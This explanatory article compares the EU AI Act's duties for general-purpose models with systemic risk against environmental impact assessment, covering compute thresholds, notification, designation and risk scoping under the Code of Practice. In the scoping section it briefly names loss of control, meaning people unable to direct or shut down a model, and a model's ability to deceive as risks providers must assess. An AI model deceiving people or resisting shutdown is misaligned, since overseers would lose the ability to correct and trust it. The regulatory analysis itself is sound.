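# EU duties for AI models with systemic risk, compared with environmental impact assessment

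## The two regimes and how to compare them

An impact assessment is a written forecast of how an activity is likely to affect people or their surroundings, made early enough to change the decision on whether and how the activity goes ahead. The European Union requires one for large construction and industrial projects under legislation that dates from 1985. That legislation is now the Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Directive, *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), as amended in 2014. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has also required companies that develop the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply.

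### How an environmental assessment proceeds

Under the EIA Directive's central rule, Member States must ensure that projects likely to have significant environmental effects because of their nature, size or location are assessed before they receive development consent. Development consent is the public authority's decision that entitles the developer to proceed. Article 1(2)(g) defines the assessment as a five-step process: the developer's report, consultation, examination by the authority, the authority's reasoned conclusion, and the integration of that conclusion into the decision.

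Suppose a national road agency plans a motorway along the edge of a wetland. EU law lists motorways among the projects that always need an assessment, so this project skips screening, the case-by-case decision on whether a project needs one. The agency is the "developer", a term that covers public bodies as well as private applicants. It may first ask the competent authority, the body its government has designated for such cases, for a scoping opinion on what the assessment report must cover and in how much detail.

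Then the agency prepares the EIA report. It describes the route and design, the likely effects on birds, water and the people living nearby, and the measures meant to avoid or reduce those effects. It also describes the other reasonable routes the agency studied and gives the main reasons for choosing this one. The report includes a baseline scenario, which describes the present state of the wetland and how it would probably develop without the road. The agency has to explain its forecasting methods and the main uncertainties, and add a summary for non-specialists.

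Environmental and local authorities then give their opinions, and the public gets at least 30 days to comment on the report. The public is entitled to comment "when all options are open", so a hearing held after the authority has decided would not satisfy the rule. If the motorway is likely to have significant effects in a neighbouring Member State, that state and its public can take part too.

The authority examines the report and the comments. It needs enough expertise to do this, in-house or on call, and must ask the agency for any necessary information missing from the report. It then reaches its reasoned conclusion, which is its own finding on the road's significant effects and may differ from the agency's. In the fifth step, the authority includes that finding in its decision. A consent must contain the reasoned conclusion and any environmental conditions, such as wildlife crossings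 or a pause in construction during the breeding season. A refusal must give the main reasons.

Under the directive, the authority must take the results of the assessment into account, but it may still approve a damaging road. In that sense, the directive imposes a duty to find out and to explain.

This five-step definition is much younger than the regime itself. The Council adopted the first version, Directive 85/337/EEC, in 1985 and gave Member States until July 1988 to write it into national law. Amendments followed in 1997, in 2003 and, through a directive on the geological storage of carbon dioxide, in 2009. In 2011 the EU codified the text, repealing the old directive and re-enacting its content as a single new one. The 2014 reform changed more of the substance. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2014/52/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) cites a 2009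 Commission report that had stressed the need to improve the principles of assessment, and gives the quality of the procedure as a reason to act. The reform added the definition, the reasoned conclusion, the requirement that competent experts prepare the report, and a rule against conflicts of interest within the authority. Parts that now look like the core of the scheme arrived almost thirty years after it began, which matters when judging an AI regime that has applied since 2025.

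### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 covers only general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. This definition, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A chatbot built on a general-purpose AI model is an AI system, and other parts of the Act govern it.

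The company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Placing on the market means making the model available there for the first time, whether for payment or free of charge. All providers of general-purpose models have the basic duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. (Some open-source models escape the documentation duties.)

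Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. A systemic risk, in the Act's sense, is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it can spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes. Article 55(1), which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full, adds four duties:

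- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously, and the provider must document it.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
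- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The first two duties correspond to the environmental assessment itself, and incident reporting corresponds to the monitoring that follows environmental consent. Cybersecurity has no obvious environmental counterpart, but it supports the other duties because someone who steals a copy of a model can run it without the provider's safeguards.

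Article 55 contains no equivalent of the EIA report. It requires providers to assess risks and document their adversarial testing, but it does not prescribe a single document, table of contents or submission date. Those come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), its Safety and Security chapter (hereafter the Code) concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and providers that do not sign must show by other adequate means that they comply with Article 55. Those that sign are called Signatories.

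A Signatory works with two documents. The Framework is a standing document that covers all its models. It explains how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, and it sets in advance the level of risk the company will accept. The Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report) covers one model, and the company submits it to the AI Office. It shows how the company applied the Framework to that model and why it judged the remaining risks acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the Code. It illustrates what a Framework can cover, with sections on monitoring after release, independent external assessors, the contents and updating of Model Reports, and who inside the company is responsible for risk.

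CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as a loop. Every Signatory must consider four specified systemic risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation) and look for others. For cyber offence, for example, a Signatory whose model is good at finding software flaws writes scenarios of how an attacker might use it, tests what the model can do, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the estimate with the risk tiers in its Framework. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses again. It is supposed to release the model only when every systemic risk has reached an acceptable level. CSET stresses that companies set these levels themselves, and sees the protection in the requirement to set them beforehand, which makes it harder to relax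 a limit when a launch is near.

### When the AI duties apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), but its parts apply in stages. The chapter containing Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. The article on fines for providers of general-purpose models did not start to apply on that date (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

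The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the AI Office could enforce the rules on these models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now act through the AI Office to request information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective or risk-reducing measures, and impose fines. The Article 55 duties were therefore legally binding for a year before the Commission could use these powers to enforce them.

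Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, under the transitional rule that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* copies from the consolidated Act. In July 2025 CSET named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in the systemic-risk class, and the later deadline applies to models of that generation.

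An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 did not change this calendar. The law, whose text is in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems are a separate category that includes remote biometric identification. The law does not amend Articles 51 to 55. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it replaces only a paragraph on how the Commission and a board of Member State representatives review codes of practice.

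### The grounds for comparison and its tests

The AI Act's first stated purpose is to improve the internal market, and Article 55 reads as a condition on selling a product. Legislators did not draft it as an environmental assessment law. The 2014 EIA amendments, by contrast, rest on the EU treaties' article on environmental policy. The Act uses the term "impact assessment" in Article 27 but not in Article 55. Article 27 provides for a fundamental rights impact assessment by certain organisations that use high-risk systems.

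The comparison is therefore analytical. It is reasonable because under both regimes the party that wants to go ahead must first investigate the harm it might cause and plan how to reduce it, and a public authority supervises the work. An EIA report deals largely with effects that the developer expects, such as traffic noise, although since 2014 it has also had to cover the effects of major accidents and disasters to which the project is vulnerable. The AI Act, by contrast, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and much of what a Model Report covers may never happen. A sharper difference is that a motorway has a site with identifiable neighbours, while a model can reach users in every Member State on the day of its release.

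Seven tests allow us to compare these two different regimes part by part. The *trigger* is the fact that brings a project or model into the regime, and a developer who avoids it avoids the rest of the regime too. *Scope* concerns which effects the assessment must cover and who decides this. The *baseline* is the state of affairs against which the assessor measures change, and a badly chosen one can make a harmful project look harmless.

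*Authorship* concerns who writes the assessment and whether anyone checks the writer's competence and independence. Under both regimes, the party with the most to gain from a favourable answer writes the assessment, which makes *outside scrutiny* important. This criterion concerns whether people other than the author and the regulator see the assessment in time to object. The *link to a decision* distinguishes an impact assessment from a research report. For the motorway, the link is the consent that a public authority grants or refuses, whereas the provider of an AI model decides whether to release it. The *remedy* is what a regulator, a court or an affected person can do when the assessment is missing or poor.

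| Stage | EIA Directive | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Project is on the mandatory list, or screening finds that it needs an assessment | Model has systemic risk; provider notifies the Commission |
| Setting the scope | Authority gives a scoping opinion if the developer asks or national law requires one | Provider identifies the risks; four are compulsory for Signatories |
| Assessment document | Developer's EIA report | Signatory's Model Report, which applies its Framework |
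| Consultation | Other authorities, the public and affected Member States comment | Article 55 provides for none |
| Examination | Authority examines the report and reaches a reasoned conclusion | AI Office receives the Model Report and can request information or access to the model |
| Decision | Authority grants or refuses development consent | Provider decides on release, after judging the risks acceptable |
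| Afterwards | Developer carries out the required measures; monitoring of significant adverse effects | Provider monitors the model and reports serious incidents; Commission can require corrective measures |

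## Which models and which projects must be assessed

A motorway must undergo environmental impact assessment because it is on a list of project types, whereas an AI model is classified as having systemic risk because of what it can do. Since nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training, the AI Act relies on how much computation the training uses.

### The compute threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model is also classified this way if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

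The definition is relative, so Article 51(2) adds the presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of cumulative training compute. The Commission must amend this figure when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. The consolidated text of July 2026 still uses 10^25.

A model must also qualify as general-purpose. The working test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI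 models* (2025), has only the original July 2025 text.

### Estimating compute before training starts

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks usually start when the provider knows that its model will meet the condition, because companies reserve their hardware long before they train.

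For many large language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to correct the model.

If a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, its estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth above the threshold. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run begins. If the company settles its plan on 10 January for a run that starts on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 24 January, five weeks before training. In the notification, the company gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.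 Some deadlines under the Code run from that notification.

The guidelines also allow training compute to be estimated from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by seconds of use, peak speed and average utilisation. At an assumed 50% utilisation and the peak speed the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second), a cluster of 20,000 H100s would finish the company's run in about two weeks. If the two-week notification period began only when training crossed the threshold, the company could finish the model before its notification was due.

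If the company chooses 150 billion parameters instead, the estimate falls to 9 × 10^24 FLOP and it has nothing to notify yet, though the Commission expects it to keep tracking its compute during and after training. Later, the company has the model generate 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which it keeps private, and uses only the best tenth for further training. The compute used to generate all the text counts, including the discarded part. At two operations per parameter per token, this adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, even before the further training. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will cross the threshold.

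| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Tests and red-teaming that do not improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Training of a larger "parent" model used for distillation |
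| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Estimates need only be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 when the true total is 1.17 × 10^25, so an honest estimate can place a model near the threshold on either side of it.

### Exceptions and designation

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The Commission gives reasons for accepting or rejecting the argument. The provider must comply with the systemic-risk duties unless and until the Commission informs it that the argument has been accepted. It must notify the Commission again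 if the facts change substantially.

This exception should become more useful over time. The Commission reads "the most advanced models" as a moving standard, and it considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. As the leading models grow, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them and its provider has a better case for the exception, unless the Commission raises the threshold first.

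One argument will not work. The Commission does not accept that a model falls outside the class because its provider has added safeguards or plans to. Such a model still poses the risks, in the Commission's view, and the safeguards belong in the provider's Article 55 work. (The Code separately allows lighter duties for a model that compares well with a safe reference model, but that model remains in the class.)

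Conversely, the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold but should be in the class. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, these individual decisions are meant to complement the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel of experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, which include the number of parameters, the data, the compute, the types of input and output, and benchmark results. In a general FAQ, the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

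The Commission can also designate a model if its provider failed to notify the Commission as required. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

### How projects enter environmental assessment

The EU's EIA Directive divides projects between two lists. Annex I contains the types that always need an assessment, many of them only above a stated size. It includes motorways, dams that hold back more than 10 million cubic metres of water, airports with a basic runway of 2,100 metres or more, and farms with more than 3,000 places for production pigs. Annex II contains types that may need an assessment, such as wind farms, shopping centres, ski lifts, and smaller versions of many Annex I projects.

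For Annex II projects, each Member State either examines them case by case, sets thresholds or criteria, or does both. Whichever it chooses, it must take account of the criteria in Annex III. These cover the project (size, pollution, accident risk, cumulative effects with other projects), its location (wetlands, nature reserves, densely populated areas) and its potential impact (probability, duration, reversibility).

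A developer planning a ski lift in a mountain forest, for example, sends the authority a description of the lift, the site and the likely significant effects. The developer may also propose measures to prevent harm, such as a different route for the cables. The authority has 90 days from receiving the full information to decide whether the lift needs an assessment. It can extend this deadline only in exceptional cases, with written reasons. Either way, it must publish its decision and the main reasons, with reference to Annex III.

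The duty to state reasons in the decision itself dates from the 2014 reform. In *Mellor* (C-75/08, 2009), the Court of Justice had held that an authority could leave reasons out of a decision not to require an assessment, as long as it gave them to any interested party who asked.

Under environmental impact assessment, the ski-lift developer can cite its new cable route as a reason to avoid a full assessment. If the authority agrees, its published decision must describe that mitigation measure. The AI provider, by contrast, must carry out the assessment and show there that its safeguards work. The AI rule is stricter here because a safeguard promised at the screening stage has not yet been tested.

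### Thresholds in court

Member States have repeatedly set thresholds that exempted too many projects. The European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022) collects the resulting judgments. In *Kraaijeveld* (C-72/95, 1996), the Court of Justice held that a state may not set a threshold so high that, in practice, every project of a certain type is exempt from assessment in advance, unless all the excluded projects, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects. The Court derived this limit from the directive's central duty to assess projects that are likely to have such effects, which states cannot narrow by setting thresholds.

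In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the Court held that even a small project can have significant effects where the surroundings are "sensitive to the slightest alteration". A state therefore exceeds its discretion if it sets thresholds by size alone and ignores the nature and location of projects. The Court later also rejected location as the sole test, in a case where Spain had required assessment of urban development projects only on non-urban land.

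In the Irish case, the Court held that developers cannot defeat the directive's purpose by splitting projects. Annex I covers new four-lane roads of 10 kilometres or more, so a developer with an 18-kilometre road might try to avoid assessment by applying for two nine-kilometre sections. The Court also ruled that several projects cannot all escape assessment when their combined effects are likely to be significant. In *Marktgemeinde Straßwalchen* (C-531/13, 2015), it added that the authority must consider a project's effects jointly with those of other projects, including projects of a different kind.

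### Whether the AI threshold has the same weaknesses

*Kraaijeveld* does not apply directly to the AI Act, because the EU legislature wrote the 10^25 threshold into the Act itself and left no Member State discretion for a court to limit. But the threshold has a similar role to the one in *Kraaijeveld*, since the legal condition is high-impact capability and compute is only used to indicate it. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

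Under the wording of Article 51, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models available would have high-impact capabilities and so would count as a model with systemic risk. In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats compute figures as the only triggers for notification until it adopts other benchmarks. The provider would therefore not have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model and designate it.

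A company could arrive at such a model by fine-tuning after the main run, which counts towards the total only by the amount of compute it uses. An extra 5% of compute could make a model much better at finding software flaws, yet raise a total of 9 × 10^24 only to 9.45 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. A model may also perform better when it uses more computation on each answer. That computation happens after training, so it does not count towards the total.

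Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, leaves a wider gap in the compute count. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a larger model generated those tokens and they are private, the compute used to generate them counts as well. The compute used to train the larger model does not count, although much of the smaller model's ability may come from that training.

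The position is less clear when a company distils its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) takes this to mean that smaller variants of a general-purpose model are general-purpose models too. By the same logic, a distilled version of a model with systemic risk would stay in the systemic-risk class. But the guidelines exclude the larger model's compute even where the two models count as the same model, which is hard to reconcile with the lifecycle passage.

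### Small models in sensitive fields

The closest AI equivalent of a small project in a sensitive place is a specialised model in a dangerous field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a protein-design model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of the information about a protein's sequence, structure and function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The larger ones, with 7 and 98 billion, are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

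Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They call these ratings subjective and did not test them experimentally. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Their legal argument does not depend on settling how much risk these tools add, because an assessment under Article 55 is the procedure for determining that.

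They conclude that ESM3 very probably falls outside the duties for models with systemic risk. It generates proteins, while the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. Annex XIII mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input or output, which suggests that legislators had models like ESM3 in mind. But the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk only if it is general-purpose.

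Their compute figure needs correcting, and the correction makes the gap larger. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens, and say that this is ten times the 10^23 threshold. The Commission's formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11), or about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching the higher figure would have taken about 165 passes through the training data. That figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better, since a single pass there takes about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The freely downloadable version therefore probably fails the compute test as well as the language test.

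A different result is still possible. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the working test may exceptionally count as general-purpose if it shows significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. A recital of the Act also refers to models with at least a billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission read "generality" broadly enough to cover many tasks within one field, designate ESM3, and then revise the guidelines. Amending Article 51 so that designation no longer depends on general-purpose status would be more robust, but slower. An environmental authority facing a small project beside a wetland has an easier task, because Annex III of the EIA Directive already requires it to consider the location.

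### Splitting a model

A single company gains little by dividing its own training into stages or versions, because the Act counts cumulative compute and the Commission treats the stages as one model. The AI rules are similar here to the Court's principle on splitting projects.

The protection is weaker when another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Steptoe notes that if the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that a version modified to that extent is one too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

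The Commission set a high threshold to spare the many businesses that adapt existing models, but for very large models the threshold becomes extremely high. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could use 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to retrain it without becoming a provider under this test. That is almost twice the compute that brings a new model into the class. A third company could then do the same. The one-third figure is only indicative of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could depart from it in an obvious case. But the test has no counterpart to the cumulation criterion in Annex III, under which an authority adds up the effects of projects by different developers.

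### Screening out of public view

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property, but does not require it to publish its decisions on exceptions. The provider sends its notification and arguments to the Commission, and the Commission sends its reasons to the provider. Both an excused model and a model whose provider wrongly failed to notify it would be missing from the published list, so an outsider could not tell them apart.

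Article 52 also sets no deadline for deciding on an exception. Delay mainly affects the provider, which has to comply while it waits. People who might object to the exception have no date by which to expect a decision and no document explaining it, whereas a neighbour of the proposed ski lift can read why the authority required no assessment and decide whether to challenge it.

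## Deciding what the assessment covers

Once a project or a model needs an assessment, someone has to decide which effects to examine. Environmental assessors call this step scoping. If the assessment leaves out an effect, nobody forecasts it or plans to reduce it.

### Scoping a motorway

Article 3 of the European Union's EIA Directive sets the outer limits. The assessment must cover a project's direct and indirect significant effects on:

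- population and human health
- biodiversity, especially the species and habitats that EU nature law protects
- land, soil, water, air and climate
- material assets, cultural heritage and the landscape
- the interaction between these factors, as when a road lowers the water table and dries out a nesting site

Article 3 also covers accidents and disasters, such as a flood that washes fuel from the motorway into the wetland.

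No project affects all these factors equally, so a scoping opinion sets out which ones need the most work. If the road agency requests an opinion, it tells the authority about the route, the design and the likely impact. Before answering, the authority must consult bodies with environmental responsibilities or local and regional powers, which here might include a nature agency, a water board and the municipalities along the route. The authority might then ask for two seasons of bird counts and a groundwater model, but only a page on archaeology.

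The agency must then base its report on the opinion. The report must also contain whatever the authority may reasonably need to reach its reasoned conclusion, and the authority can still ask for missing information later.

However, the agency does not have to ask for an opinion. The directive lets Member States require their authorities to give one in every case. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) would have made scoping compulsory. The authority would have determined, among other things, which environmental features the project was likely to affect, which alternatives the developer should consider and which methods it should use. In return, the authority could have asked for more information later only if new circumstances justified it.

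The Commission presented compulsory scoping as a way to improve the quality of assessments. It expected all but three of its amendments to bring significant benefits at no extra administrative cost, and scoping was not one of the three. But the 2014 text required scoping only at the developer's request and dropped the proposed limit on later questions. Where national law does not require a scoping opinion and the developer does not ask for one, the developer alone makes the first decision on scope.

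### The Code's two routes

AI providers always make the first decision about what the assessment covers. Measure 2.1 of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* requires Signatories to use two routes to identify systemic risks.

One route is a fixed list of four specified systemic risks, which a Signatory must include for every model:

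- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by reducing the expertise someone needs to make a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
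- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The other route is an open search, in which the Signatory lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. The list is based on five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including major accidents, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and concentration of power.

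The Signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Appendix 1.2 turns the three parts of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk into essential characteristics: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the EU market, and spread at scale through other products. Six further characteristics contribute to the judgement without being essential:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
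- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly.
- It can set off other risks.
- It is hard to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, such as a model's ability to deceive and its number of users. Measure 2.2 requires the Signatory to develop scenarios of how each risk it identifies by either route might lead to harm.

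### One risk through the open search

Suppose a Signatory is preparing to release a model for general conversation. Some of its staff worry that heavy users will become dependent on the model, or that it will agree with people who are losing touch with reality. Damage to public mental health is not one of the four specified risks, so the assessment will cover it only if it passes through the open search, where the Signatory can drop it at several points.

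Public mental health is among the examples that Signatories "will draw upon" when compiling their list of risks, so this provider would struggle to justify ignoring it. A company whose model only writes software could more plausibly conclude that this risk does not stem from its model.

**Specificity to high-impact capabilities.** This is the easiest place to drop the risk. The provider can argue that older and weaker chatbots also foster dependence, so the harm is not specific to the most advanced models. Whether that argument works depends on what "specific" means, and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compare three readings:

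- If the whole category of harm must be new, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- If the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models, mental health could qualify, but someone has to show the increase.
- If the risk need only arise from abilities that advanced models have, even when weaker models share them, mental health qualifies easily.

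Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk fits the Act best. Oddly, under this reading a harm to users does not count as systemic, however serious it is, if every chatbot, old or new, causes it to the same degree. The provider could keep the risk on its list by showing that a more persuasive model with a longer memory creates stronger attachment, but it has little incentive to look for that evidence.

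The definition of systemic risk refers to an impact on the EU market. The provider could read "market" narrowly, as commercial, and say that loneliness and delusion are not market effects. Hacker and colleagues reject that reading, partly because the definition also refers to negative effects on public health and fundamental rights, though they acknowledge that the wording does not settle the point.

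If other companies build a model into companion apps and customer-service tools, the harm could spread to all of those products. The provider might argue that the harm comes from how those companies design their apps.

Some of the contributing characteristics here suggest that the risk is systemic, and others do not. The risk grows with the number of users and may be hard to reverse, but it usually develops slowly and does not depend on a few malicious people. The Code has no scoring rule for weighing these characteristics, and the provider decides whether the risk is systemic.

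**Writing the scenarios.** Even if the risk stays in the assessment, the provider chooses an "appropriate" number of scenarios and their level of detail. It could include a scenario about a healthy adult who overuses the model but none about a teenager in crisis.

Several parts of the Code limit this freedom. Its recitals call for a good-faith reading of Appendix 1 where there is doubt, and for precaution where the science is incomplete. Signatories are supposed to consider how quickly people are adopting the models when they identify risks. They must also consider serious incidents, near misses and information from monitoring, so a provider that drops a risk before one release may have to include it before the next. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider that wrongly drops a systemic risk could still be in breach of Article 55.

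The Digital Services Act, another EU law, treats the same harm differently. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four groups of risk. According to Hacker and colleagues, one group includes public health, the protection of minors and serious mental harm, such as behavioural addiction. The operator of a large social network therefore has to assess this kind of harm without first showing that it is specific to the most advanced networks.

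### The dispute over fundamental rights

The open search is a compromise that followed a public dispute over the drafts. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five compulsory risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, for example by automated decision systems. It put privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on a separate list of additional risks, which Signatories would have committed to consider.

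The third draft, published on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", which also included other risks to fundamental rights. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT) told Euronews (2025) that assessing the most serious of these risks would now be optional. *Civil society’s urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), a joint letter from groups including 5Rights Foundation and ARTICLE 19, called the change a "downgrading". The signatories argued that it replaced investigating risks with letting companies select them.

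People who had negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament and the Council objected too. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, one of the drafters' arguments for the change was that general-purpose models have many downstream uses that the developer does not directly know about, so the companies behind those uses should be responsible for infringements of human rights. For example, a bank that uses a model to rank loan applicants chooses the data, the instructions and the cut-off score, and the model's developer may never learn that the bank is using it this way.

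The drafters also wrote that other laws deal better with these risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) goes through those laws and finds gaps in each:

- An application built on a model with systemic risk may fall outside the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Even inside them, the system's provider only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, which may exclude a bias in the underlying model.
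- Data protection law applies to some models but not to others, depending on a case-by-case analysis.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from the largest platforms and search engines.
- The Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant digital companies, requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

Developers also control things that downstream companies cannot see. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) points out that the developer is often the only party able to inspect and clean the training data. Outsiders found child sexual abuse material in one well-known dataset, LAION-5B, only because the dataset was open. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that signed the joint letter, compares models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle that uses them.

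The argument from downstream use is a good reason not to make developers solve every downstream problem, but a weaker reason to excuse them from looking for those problems. The second draft itself recognised that a provider might be able to assess a risk it could not mitigate. In environmental assessment, a road agency has to forecast the noise and exhaust from cars on its motorway, even though it does not control who drives there. Similarly, a developer could test whether its model rates loan applications differently when only the applicant's name changes, and every bank that uses the model could benefit from the result.

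The drafters' legal argument is harder to answer. They read the Act as covering only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and its definition of systemic risk includes those words. Benifei and colleagues reply that the draft confuses the criteria for classifying a model with the risks its provider must assess, but they leave out the words about specificity when they quote the definition. The drafters kept to their view in a statement accompanying the final Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They asked the Commission to confirm that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

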